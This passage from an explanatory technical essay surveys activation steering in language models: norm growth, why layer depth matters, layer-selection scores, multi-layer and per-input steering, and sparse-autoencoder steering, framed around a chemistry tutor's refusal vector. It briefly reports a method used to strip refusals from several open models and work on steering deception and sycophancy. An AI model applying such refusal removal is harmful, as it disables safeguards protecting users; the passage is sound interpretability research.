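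The residual stream's length often grows faster than the square root of the number of additions, which is the rate expected if every addition had the same length and was perpendicular to the stream. The blog post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* found an average increase of about 4.5% per layer in GPT2-XL, which multiplies the length by roughly eight over its 48 layers. The post's favoured explanation is that normalisation makes it easier for a layer to overshadow old features with slightly larger new ones than to cancel them exactly.

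The residual stream's length grows across layers in a pattern that differs between models. *Angular Steering* found exponential growth in all the models it tested, but the pattern varied even within one model family. In Qwen2.5-7B, Dang and Ngo saw rapid growth in the early layers, a stable middle and a sharp rise near the output. A model's designers can also prevent most of the growth. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the residual stream by the square root of the number of accumulated additions, which would keep the stream's length roughly constant if the additions were perpendicular and equally long.

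### Steering at the last layer

After the last layer only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix $U$ remain. Setting the normalisation aside, the logits are $o=Uh^L$, and steering changes them to

$$o'=U(h^L+\alpha v)=o+\alpha Uv$$

The shift $\alpha Uv$ doesn't depend on $h^L$, so it adds the same bias to the token logits for every prompt and at every position where the developer adds the vector. Its effect on probabilities still depends on the context. If the shift adds 2 to the logit of "Sorry" and leaves the other logits unchanged, it multiplies the odds of "Sorry" by $e^2\approx7.4$. A probability of 10% rises to 45%, while one of 0.1% rises only to 0.7%.

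Increasing $\alpha$ does not keep favouring the same words. With $b=Uv$ for the bias per unit of strength, the probability $p_k$ of token $k$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_k}{d\alpha}=p_k\Big(b_k-\sum_j p_j b_j\Big)$$

The sum is the average bias under the current probabilities, and it rises with $\alpha$. Token $k$ gains probability until this average exceeds $b_k$, then loses it to tokens with a larger bias. The probability of "Sorry" might therefore peak at a moderate strength, then fall as the model shifts to a word that fits the vector better but doesn't form a coherent sentence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove the same rise and fall for most tokens in a simplified model, and observe it in real language models steered at a middle layer.

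In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a single vector, added as a fixed bias at one layer, to improve a model's mathematics. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a last-layer vector closed more than half of the gap between the original model and one with all its weights trained. The vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

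In Llama 3.1 8B the favoured word was "Step", and the vector helped less. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, appending the word worked better than steering. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector disturbs later steps because its effect isn't limited to the first word. A last-layer refusal vector would cause the same problem if the tutor's developer added it throughout the answer.

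### What normalisation changes

Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length, multiplies it by $\sqrt d$ (where $d$ is the number of entries) and scales each entry by a learned weight. With these weights in a diagonal matrix $G$, the steered logits at the last layer are

$$o'=\frac{\lVert h^L\rVert}{\lVert h^L+\alpha v\rVert}\,o+\frac{\alpha\sqrt d}{\lVert h^L+\alpha v\rVert}\,UGv$$

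The second term still raises the logits of the same tokens in every context, since $UGv$ is fixed, but its size now varies and is smaller where the stream's norm is larger. The first term multiplies the model's own logits by a common factor. If the vector increases the stream's norm, this factor is less than one. The differences between the model's own logits then shrink, even for tokens unrelated to the vector.

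As $\alpha$ grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches a constant, so the output no longer depends on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this happens at any layer if the developer steers every position. The later blocks normalise their input, which limits how much they can add to the stream, so a long enough vector outweighs everything else in it. Extremely strong steering therefore acts as a token bias even at an early layer. At $\alpha=200$, for example, a vector for "evil" gave high probability to words such as "horrifying" and "murderous".

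### Steering at an earlier layer

At moderate strength, the later layers respond to the vector as well as carrying it forward. For a small $\alpha$, the logits on prompt $x$ change approximately linearly:

$$o(h^l+\alpha v)\approx o(h^l)+\alpha J^l(x)\,v$$

$J^l(x)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the stream at layer $l$. Let $A^k(x)$ be the corresponding matrix for what layer $k$ adds to the stream. For a single position, and again without the final normalisation,

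$$J^l(x)=U\,(I+A^L(x))\cdots(I+A^{l+1}(x))$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying this out gives $Uv$, the fixed bias from before, plus terms such as $UA^k(x)v$ for the routes through later layers. These other terms depend on the prompt. At $l=L$ there are no later layers and only $Uv$ is left.

This dependence could make an earlier vector selective. Suppose a neuron in a later MLP responds to the refusal direction only when the prompt mentions a restricted chemical. Its derivative is zero on other prompts, so the same vector raises the chance of refusal more for a request about that chemical than for a question about table salt. But the dependence could also make the vector weakest on an unfamiliar jailbreak. The approximation fails for larger $\alpha$, since the vector can itself switch neurons on or off.

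In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sinii and colleagues found that the effect of steering on later layers varied with context but kept a common direction. At each later layer, they compared the change steering caused at each token with the average change across tokens, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was at least 0.8 one layer after the injection, fell over further layers but stayed above 0.3, and rose again towards the output.

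Steering any of the earlier layers produced similar average changes at the end of the stack, with a similarity of at least 0.75 to one another. The change from steering the last layer had a similarity of only about 0.21 to them, so even one layer after the intervention made a large difference. When the researchers added the second-to-last layer's vector after the final block instead of before it, accuracy fell. Most of the benefit in Qwen came from the final block's MLP and the direct route to the unembedding, while attention patterns changed little. These vectors came from training on mathematics, and a difference-of-means vector for refusal might spread through the layers differently.

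### Why very early and very late layers may steer poorly

Reports that middle layers steer best often don't separate the effect of depth from the effect of steering strength. *How Far Can You Steer?* found the best layers at 35% to 52% of the depth in three models and at 63% to 70% in Qwen2.5, but its initial scan used $\alpha=\pm1$ at every layer without equalising relative strength. Another experiment in the paper held relative strength at 20% and measured how far steering one behaviour shifted six others. The average shift was 0.036 at 42% of the depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths tested. Depth therefore matters even when relative strength is equal, at least for these unintended effects.

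The direction may not exist yet at early layers. Dang and Ngo found that harmful and harmless prompts in Qwen2.5-7B overlapped almost completely along their chosen direction in the early layers, separated clearly in the middle layers, and separated less strongly near the end. Where the two sets overlap, the difference between their means comes mostly from noise or from differences unrelated to refusal.

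Later layers may also undo an early change. In *Subliminal Clocks* (2026), researchers altered an internal signal for time at layer 6 of diffusion language models. By the final layers, probes gave nearly the same reading as without steering, unless the researchers had pushed the signal to an extreme value. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering a range of layers affected the model's output, but steering at one layer did not change its behaviour. The effect of steering at one layer disappeared from probe readings within a few layers.

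Both papers describe this as correction, but the probe reading could also fade because the change has moved to directions that a probe at a later layer misses. Sinii and colleagues found that the changes from early steering soon became nearly perpendicular to the vectors they had trained for later layers, even though early steering still improved the answers. The unchanged behaviour in *Stories in Space* is better evidence that the effect was lost, though it does not show that the network has a mechanism for repairing its activations. *MoRFI* (2026) found that rather different activations at a middle layer led to similar improvements, and suggests that later layers correct imprecise interventions. This explanation is also an interpretation rather than a direct measurement.

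Steering at a late layer leaves little computation to turn the vector into anything more complex than a preference for certain words. If the developer steers only the prompt, the answer also has few layers left in which to attend to the altered positions. *Line of Sight* (2025) found a related pattern in vision-language models, where steering the image tokens had less effect at deeper layers. Setting those tokens' residual stream to zero was catastrophic at early layers but mattered far less from about halfway through the model. These results support the paper's hypothesis that late layers no longer use the image positions, although keeping the vector's length constant may also have weakened steering at later layers.

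*Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that steering a 2-billion-parameter model with SAE features stopped working properly at 92% of the model's depth, where the text became incoherent. The paper attributes this to the length of the residual stream's vectors, which was about 188 there compared with 75 two layers earlier and made the added vectors 2.5 times as long. But if the added vectors grew in proportion to the stream, their relative strength did not change, so their greater length alone would not explain the failure. In a 9-billion-parameter model, most features at 86% of the depth needed larger coefficients than any the researchers tried.

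Steering nevertheless works best near the last layer for some behaviours. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested facts and simple patterns with one-word answers, such as the country that a city belongs to. In Gemma-2-2B, a difference-of-means vector had no effect on these answers at the middle layer but worked at late layers such as layer 22 of 26. A small non-linear network could recover the answers from the stream at layer 15, but applying the unembedding at that layer never gave the right word. The vector worked only at layers where the unembedding could decode the answer. This fits the last-layer derivation, because a fixed bias is enough to replace "London" with "Paris".

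Refusal behaved differently in Billa's tests, where a difference-of-means steering vector worked at the middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) also found that the useful layers depend strongly on the concept.

A common explanation for the advantage of middle layers is that the first layers process the meaning of the input tokens and the last layers prepare the output tokens, so steering at either end disrupts basic language processing. *Steering by Influence* (2026) proposes this as a hypothesis for future work. The experiments above are compatible with it, but none of them isolates these roles.

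### Recovery during the response

A model can also recover after steering has affected its text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. They added a randomly chosen SAE feature at every generated token and set its strength so that the first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the answers and looked for explicit restarts such as "wait, that's not right". McKenzie and colleagues counted a recovery when the last attempt scored higher than the first.

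While being steered towards body positions, Llama-3.3-70B began one answer about probability by discussing standing and sitting. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and explained probability, which raised its score from 0 to 75. Such recoveries occurred in 3.8% of this model's 4,877 steered responses, and restarts of any kind in 7.4%. The four smaller models recovered in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. These counts miss responses that return to the topic without saying so.

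The researchers next looked for SAE features that contribute to recovery and found 26 that responded differently to matching and mismatched pairs of questions and answers. Setting all 26 to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features with similar activity gave a rate of 4.2%. On 20 new questions, removing the 26 features lowered the rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, but with fewer than 240 responses per condition, this is a difference of about three recoveries. Eight of the 26 features were more active on matching answers than on mismatched ones, so the set does not simply detect off-topic text.

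Much of the self-correction may be a response to the off-topic text rather than the result of monitoring activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these corrections succeeded. In comparable runs with steering on throughout, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of the corrections succeeded. The off-topic text alone was therefore enough to trigger a correction, and continued steering made correction harder.

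It is less clear why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. In 447 recoveries, the text after the correction scored 54.5 on a separate relevance scale. When the model continued from an equally long on-topic passage under the same steering, the continuation scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 without a passage. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that recent on-topic text accounts for only about half of the improvement. But they selected these episodes because the correction had succeeded, which biases the comparison in favour of the original text.

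The worry is that the tutor will begin with a refusal and then return to the request. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering towards safety-relevant behaviour, so the 3.8% recovery rate is weak evidence of how often this would happen. Adding an instruction to notice and correct digressions raised the rate to 14.8%, which suggests that the prompt can considerably strengthen a model's resistance to steering.

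The steering layer may also affect recovery. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 of 80, although the SAE came from layer 50. They report that recoveries were clearer at layer 33, and suggest that steering earlier leaves more computation for the model to process and correct the disturbance. They chose the layer after seeing this, acknowledge that the choice could introduce bias, and give no recovery rates for layer 50. The mismatch between the two layers probably doesn't fully explain the recoveries, because vectors computed from Wikipedia titles at layer 33 itself gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%.

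Gemma-2-27B also recovered more often when steered at layer 22 than at layer 34, though its recovery rates were very low. The researchers again kept the layer with more recoveries. Three of the smaller models were steered at about 60% of their depth, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B, so the comparison between models doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of steering depth.

Steering at a later layer could instead make recovery easier, if recovery depends mainly on processing the text. The layers below the steering site process the off-topic words without the vector, and there are more of these layers when the site is later. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to steer one model at several layers, with a vector computed at each and a strength chosen to damage the first attempt equally.

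## How the steering layer is chosen

The best steering layer varies with the model and the behaviour, so the chemistry tutor's developer has to find the one that suits this case. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, testing at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable for a concept even though it works well at another layer. The most direct way to find the best layer is to steer at every layer and compare the results. Other methods estimate the best layer from activations alone, or choose a layer separately for each request.

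### Sweeping the layers

In a sweep, the developer computes a vector at every layer, steers at one layer at a time, and keeps the layer with the best results on held-out examples. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, did this for 13 behaviours with 1,000 two-option questions each. They measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that shows the behaviour, $y_+$, over the other answer, $y_-$:

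$$m(\alpha)=\log p_\alpha(y_+)-\log p_\alpha(y_-)$$

They computed $m$ at seven coefficients $\alpha$ from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. Its slope, which they call steerability, is the shift in preference per unit of $\alpha$. They swept over the layers and kept the one with the highest average slope. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, testing the six non-zero coefficients at every layer takes 192 steered passes per question.

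Each pass takes little compute when the answer is a single letter. The tutor's developer would have to generate and grade whole answers, including answers to harmless questions to count over-refusals. Also, if $\alpha$ is the same at every layer, the relative strength of the steering differs between layers.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* offers a way to shorten the search. Before any steering, the method computes directional agreement at each layer from activations at the boundary between prompt and response. Layers with high agreement were more likely to steer well at a suitable coefficient, so the developer can try those layers first.

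### Scoring layers without steering

Several methods score each layer without steered runs, using the activations the developer recorded to compute the steering vector. LayerNavigator and TopoSteer use matched pairs of examples, one with the behaviour and one without. For the tutor, a pair could be a request followed by a refusal and the same request followed by an answer. The displacement $\delta_l^i$ is the difference between the two activations of pair $i$ at layer $l$, and the steering vector $v^l$ is the average displacement.

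Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, add a score for discriminability to one for consistency:

$$S_l=D_l+C_l,\qquad D_l=\frac{B_l}{B_l+W_l},\qquad C_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\delta_l^i,v^l)$$

$B_l$ is the scatter between the two groups' means along the steering vector, and $W_l$ is the scatter within the groups. $D_l$ therefore approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart. $C_l$ is high when the individual displacements point the same way as their average. The developer computes the score at every layer and steers at the one or few layers with the highest scores.

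*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) tested LayerNavigator on five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about six persona traits, such as conscientiousness. Steering at the layer LayerNavigator ranked highest raised the probability of the trait-matching answer by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 points at a random layer.

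In *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) found, for each of six traits, the single layer with the largest average effect on the test questions themselves, which is the best a sweep could do. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this layer raised the average probability from 77.6% to 85.3%, while LayerNavigator's layer raised it to 81.2%, about half the gain. In Aya-Expanse-8B, the best layer raised it by 1.9 points and LayerNavigator's by less than half a point. LayerNavigator's choice can also be unstable. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) found that rewording the examples without changing their meaning could shift the choice by many layers.

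Dang and Ngo use the sign of a projection instead. They compute a difference of means at every layer and keep the one direction $\hat d$ with the highest average cosine similarity to all the others. They then project the mean activations of both groups, $\mu_P^l$ and $\mu_N^l$, onto it and steer wherever the projections have opposite signs:

$$(\mu_P^l\cdot\hat d)\,(\mu_N^l\cdot\hat d)<0$$

The method applies a norm-preserving rotation at these layers. It was used to remove refusals from eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It generally worked better than earlier steering methods, particularly on small models, and kept the text coherent. But the earlier methods also change the activation differently, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from choosing layers. It also does not include a layer sweep.

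The sign test depends on where zero happens to lie. The method skips a layer where the two groups have mean projections of 3 and 9, but steers at a layer where they are −0.1 and 0.1, even though those means are much closer together.

TopoSteer, the method that Nguyen and colleagues propose, scores how widely the displacements scatter. The developer rescales every coordinate of the activations to mean zero and standard deviation one, then treats the displacements at a layer as a cloud of points, $\Delta_l$. A minimum spanning tree connects all these points with the smallest possible total length of line. That length is the score:

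$$s_l=\sum_{e\in\mathrm{MST}(\Delta_l)}w(e)$$

where $w(e)$ is the length of edge $e$. The developer picks the layers with the longest trees and adds the ordinary steering vectors there, without the rescaling. A few outliers or two separate clusters can also produce a long tree, so Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking how much of the length comes from the longest edge.

Suppose three displacements at one layer lie on a line at 2, 3 and 4, so the tree connecting them has length 2. At another layer they lie at 1, 3 and 5. The average is still 3, but the tree has length 4, so TopoSteer ranks the second layer higher. This is surprising because an average describes tightly clustered displacements better than scattered ones.

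### Where the scores disagree

Nguyen and colleagues prove that TopoSteer and LayerNavigator's discriminability term can rank layers in opposite orders. If the variation between examples grows by a factor $\sigma$ while the group means and the rescaling stay fixed, the tree's length also grows by $\sigma$, whereas discriminability becomes

$$D_l(\sigma)=\frac{B_l}{B_l+\sigma^2W_l}$$

With $B_l=W_l$, doubling the variation lowers $D_l$ from 0.5 to 0.2. The proof does not establish which ranking predicts steering better, so this has to be tested by experiment. The following table gives the experimental probability of the trait-matching answer, in per cent, averaged over steering at one, two and three layers. The unit-length variant of TopoSteer scales every displacement to length one before building the tree.

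| Layer choice | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.7 | 77.6 | 64.3 | 85.2 | 82.7 | 75.3 |
| Random | 73.1 | 83.2 | 62.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 | 77.5 |
| Discriminability only | 76.5 | 81.8 | 59.1 | 85.8 | 82.4 | 77.1 |
| LayerNavigator | 76.8 | 84.2 | 64.9 | 85.6 | 82.8 | 78.8 |
| TopoSteer | 78.2 | 84.5 | 62.3 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 78.9 |
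| TopoSteer, unit length | 77.2 | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.6 | 83.5 | 81.5 |

Standard TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in seven of the 15 combinations of model and number of layers, lost in seven and tied in one. The unit-length variant won ten, lost four and tied one. Most of its average lead comes from Qwen2.5-3B, and without that model it leads by only about half a point. Nguyen and colleagues criticise LayerNavigator's consistency term for ignoring the lengths of the displacements, but the unit-length variant ignores them too and does better than the standard one, which weakens that part of the argument for TopoSteer.

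For conscientiousness in Qwen2.5-3B, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 51.6%, while the unit-length variant chose layers 33 to 35, close to the output, and reached 84.9%. Steering this late may change the probability of a single "Yes" or "No" more readily than it would change a long answer.

With one steered layer in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the two versions of TopoSteer reached 83.4% and 82.7%. Nelwan and Wicaksono report almost the same baselines for this model as Nguyen and colleagues, so their results are roughly comparable. Both versions scored above LayerNavigator (81.3%) and below the best fixed layer for each trait (85.3%).

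Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues report in *Predictable Steering* that discriminability reliably identifies the best layer. They measure it with $d'$, usually defined as the distance between the two groups' means along the steering direction, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. For groups of equal size, $D=d'^2/(d'^2+4)$, so $D$ and $d'$ rank layers identically on the same activations. Yet in the table, discriminability alone did slightly worse than a random choice. Different behaviours or models might explain the conflict, but a developer can't assume that the layer with the best separation is the best place to steer.

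In the persona questions, the trait-matching answer is "Yes" for half of the pairs and "No" for the other half, so the difference between these two words cancels in the average displacement. The tutor's examples would lack this balance. If every positive example begins with "Sorry", that word's contribution won't cancel and could affect both the vector and the scores.

### When a layer can steer an answer

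Billa scores layers with the model's own unembedding matrix. At each layer, $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is the share of prompts for which applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream already gives the correct next token. A second score, $A_{\mathrm{mlp}}$, is calculated the same way after a small trained network corrects the residual stream.

These scores divide layers into three groups. Where $A_{\mathrm{mlp}}$ is low, the model has not yet represented the answer, and Billa predicts that no steering method can work. Where $A_{\mathrm{mlp}}$ is high but $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is low, the answer is present in a form the unembedding cannot use, so a difference of means fails, although a non-linear method might succeed. A difference of means works where $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is high. This explains the earlier result with factual answers in Gemma-2-2B.

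The developer chooses the layer with the highest $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$. Billa estimates that this takes about a thirtieth as much work as a full sweep in a 32-layer model. In Gemma-2-2B, steering at the chosen layer had at least 99.7% of its effect at the best layer for arithmetic, sequences, word changes and analogies. For geography, the chosen layer was 25, where steering had 0.1% of its effect at layer 22. The vectors for word changes and analogies came from only four and three prompts with the target answer, respectively, although Billa warns against using fewer than ten.

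The advantage over the middle layer was large for these tasks. Billa divided the increase in the target word's probability by the change in the model's output on 50 unrelated prompts. For sequences such as days of the week, this ratio was 1.31 at layer 24 and 0.000 at layer 13.

Across 24 concepts with two possible answers, the highest $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ at any layer correlated with the largest steering effect, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The evidence for using $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ to choose a layer is weaker, because both $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ and the steering effect increase with depth. After controlling for depth, their correlation across the first five types of task was 0.51.

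These tests cover only one-token answers. $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ reflects only the direct route to the output, and the routes through later layers may matter more for refusal. Billa says refusal steering worked at the middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B because the two groups are clearly separated there. But good separation alone cannot explain the refusal result, because in the factual tests a trained classifier was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

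The prediction for the first regime also covers more than the experiments tested, since they injected only differences of means. As in the earlier example of coordinate $q$, a developer may be able to control a model through a direction that carries no information about the input.

### Steering at several layers

Steering at several layers can have a larger effect, but a 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers and 201,376 sets of five. LayerNavigator and TopoSteer avoid searching through these sets by taking the highest-scoring layers. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) instead tests each layer's vector as a classifier on the data that produced it, and steers at every layer where the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, exceeds 0.7. Billa's classifier results are a reason for caution about this test too.

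Vectors and scores computed in the unsteered model may no longer apply after another layer is steered. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also tried choosing layers one at a time, recomputing the vectors and scores in the steered model after each choice. With three layers, this gave worse results than steering all three at once in four of the five models, for both versions of TopoSteer.

Nelwan and Wicaksono searched all sets of three layers for each question and found that the three layers with the largest individual effects did almost as well as the best set, with an average difference of at most about 2.6 points. They attribute this to the useful layers lying in a narrow middle band, where the average cosine similarity between vectors was above 0.6, so neighbouring layers could largely replace one another. Where steering had room to help, a third of the best sets in Llama included one of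 the first three layers, which had almost no effect, so the other two layers would have been enough.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reduce the search by steering five neighbouring layers, which leaves only 28 possible windows. They studied deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To choose the window, they show the model a transcript, ask whether it contains the behaviour, and record the probability of "YES" minus that of "NO". With $u^-$ and $u^+$ for the averages of this difference on transcripts without and with the behaviour, and $u^-_{\text{steered}}$ for the first group under steering, the normalised indirect effect is

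$$\mathrm{NIE}=\frac{u^-_{\text{steered}}-u^-}{u^+-u^-}$$

Bajwa and Poesio calculate the effect of steering each layer alone, where 0 means steering did nothing and 1 means it closed the whole gap. They then choose the five neighbouring layers with the highest total effect. Each layer receives its own vector, scaled so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour to the average with it.

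They choose the detection layer by a different metric because a probe has to rank transcripts correctly, even if the model never uses the direction it reads. They pick the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random transcript with the behaviour above a random one without it. For deception, the steering window was layers 11 to 15 and the detection layer was 12. For high stakes and sycophancy, the steering window was layers 6 to 10, but detection worked best at layers 20 and 19 respectively. A tutor that combined a probe with steering might likewise need a different layer for each.

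It is less clear that these windows are the best places to change what the model writes, because the NIE measures how the model judges a transcript. On unfamiliar deception data, steering changed this judgement but barely changed how deceptive the model's own replies were. For sycophancy on mathematics questions, a steering coefficient of 1 gave an NIE of −0.92, so the model judged the transcripts to be less sycophantic. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the model's own replies under the same steering an average sycophancy rating of 9.4 out of 10, up from about 1. The steered replies were also much less coherent, and each average covered only 24 replies.

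### Choosing a layer for each input

Gadgil and colleagues show that the best steering layer can depend on the input even in a very small network. Their model maps each of four tokens to a next token and has a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, between its layers. With suitable weights, steering works best at the first layer for two of the tokens and at the second layer for the other two.

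The best site for steering can depend on the input, as a single neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ shows. Adding 1 to $x$ raises the output by 2 when $x=3$ but has no effect when $x=-5$. Adding 1 after the neuron raises the output by 1 in both cases, so the earlier site is better for the first input and the later site is better for the second.

The construction proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common in language models. Gadgil and colleagues therefore compared each question's best layer with the fixed layer from their sweep. Steerability at the best layer was on average 55% higher in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% higher in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The best layer was an average of 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen. These figures are upper limits, because the best of 32 or 40 layers for a question can never score below the fixed layer.

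A useful method has to predict the best layer without trying every one. Gadgil and colleagues label each training question with its best layer, train a small network to predict that layer from an embedding of the prompt, and steer new prompts at the predicted layer. They report consistent gains over steering at the layer chosen by a sweep, including on prompts unlike the training data. Prediction adds less than a second per prompt.

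Nelwan and Wicaksono extend this approach to several layers. Choosing the layers is difficult here without labels, because you can't judge whether a layer helps until you know which answer steering should favour. In the persona data, that answer is "Yes" for some questions and "No" for others. The correct answer is available during training but not when a user asks a new question.

The system learns to rank layers from the prompt's embedding, and a second classifier predicts which answer steering should favour. With three layers per question, the predicted ranking achieved 93% of the exhaustive search's gain in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 65% in Aya-Expanse-8B. These percentages exclude questions where the model already gave the trait-matching answer a probability of at least 99%, which left only 8 to 32 questions per trait for Aya.

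Nguyen and colleagues compared this system with standard TopoSteer on five models. It averaged 81.3% against TopoSteer's 78.9%, but took 15.9 minutes instead of 8.4 to run all six tasks. Their unit-length variant of TopoSteer averaged 81.5%, so choosing layers per question was no better on average than using that variant.

Using a fixed set of layers steers every input equally, including inputs that need little or no steering. When Nelwan and Wicaksono steered Llama at the three layers with the largest average effects, the probability of the trait-matching answer fell below the unsteered level for three of the six traits. For one of those traits, the probability was 81.7% without steering, 89.2% with steering at one layer and 73.6% with steering at three.

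They treat this set as the best any fixed choice can do, but LayerNavigator's three layers did better on four of the six traits. Layers that work best individually may not work best together, so the experiment does not rule out a better fixed set.

Stronger steering also damaged the text. Nelwan and Wicaksono counted 942 cases in which perplexity rose by more than 100, and 915 of these came from one trait in Llama. For that trait, the number grew from 30 with three layers to 624 with five. Choosing layers for each input did not by itself prevent the damage, which also occurred when they steered each question at a fixed number of its own best layers. LayerNavigator's fixed layer sets caused none of these cases but also produced the smallest gains.

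The system therefore also adapts the number of layers. It adds layers in order of their predicted rank, runs a short steered pass after each addition, and stops when the guessed answer gains no more probability or the model no longer gives a clear yes or no. It steered an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya. Across the two models, this kept nearly all of the gain from steering three layers. In Llama, it also reduced the average rise in perplexity from 9.4 to 5.6.

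Each additional pass would delay the tutor's answer. The classifier would also have to predict whether a request should be refused, which is the decision the developer wanted steering to improve.

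## Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

A difference-of-means vector for the chemistry tutor may mix refusing with recognising a restricted chemical, so the developer might prefer to steer only with sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features that seem to concern refusal. Researchers disagree about how well this works, partly because they choose features differently and partly because they use "SAE steering" to mean several different operations.

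### Adding, clamping and replacing

The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat h$:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, it keeps an entry only if the entry reaches a learned threshold. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $d_i$ of feature $i$, so the approximation is a weighted sum of directions, and the reconstruction error $e$ is whatever the sum misses:

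$$\hat h=b_{\mathrm{dec}}+\sum_i z_i d_i,\qquad e=h-\hat h$$

The simplest way to steer is to add $\alpha d_i$ to the activation, as Duan (2026) does in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. The developer needs the encoder to find the feature beforehand, but not while the model runs. Once the feature is found, $d_i$ can be used like any other steering vector, and its relative strength matters in the same way.

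Clamping sets the feature's activation to a chosen value $c$. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, encode the activation, change the one entry, decode, and add the reconstruction error back. The error then cancels:

$$h'=\hat h+(c-z_i)\,d_i+e=h+(c-z_i)\,d_i$$

The encoder has to run at every steered position, because the size of the push depends on how active the feature already is.

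One can also pass the edited reconstruction on to the next layer and discard the error. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, do this after raising the feature by $s$ times the highest activation of any feature, $a_{\max}$:

$$h'=h+s\,a_{\max}\,d_i-e$$

Even at $s=0$ this changes the activation by $-e$, so some of the damage to the text may come from the SAE's approximation and not from the feature.

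| Operation | New activation | Encoder at run time | Introduces reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a decoder direction | $h+\alpha d_i$ | Not needed | No |
| Clamping, with the error added back | $h+(c-z_i)d_i$ | Needed to read $z_i$ | No |
| Replacing with the edited reconstruction | $h+(z_i'-z_i)d_i-e$ | Needed for all features | Yes |

Here $z_i'$ is the feature's value after the edit. Suppose a refusal feature has activation 0 on a school question and 6 on a restricted request. Adding $4d_i$ pushes both towards refusal by the same amount. Clamping the feature to 4 pushes the school question by $+4d_i$ and the restricted request by $-2d_i$, which weakens refusal where the developer most wants it. To avoid such reversals, Duan adds the direction instead of clamping the feature.

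### Which layers have an SAE

An SAE's encoder is unlikely to give meaningful values at any site other than the one it was trained on. A developer can still add a decoder direction at another layer, as McKenzie and colleagues did in Llama-3.3-70B, but the direction may not have the same meaning there.

Gemma Scope has SAEs for every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which helps to explain why so many experiments use these two models. Labels narrow the choice further. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering methods, tested layers 10 and 20 of the smaller model and layers 20 and 31 of the larger one. According to Jørgensen and Hansen, they used SAEs whose features already had labels on the website Neuronpedia. (Gemma Scope counts layers from zero, so the last layers are 25 and 41.)

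If a model has no published SAEs, the developer would have to train one. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), an annotated song by one of AxBench's creators, puts the training compute for Gemma Scope at roughly $210,000 to $350,000, excluding the cost of producing and storing the activations. That estimate is for the whole collection. A single SAE would cost far less, but a developer who wants to compare layers needs one for each layer.

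### Input features and output features

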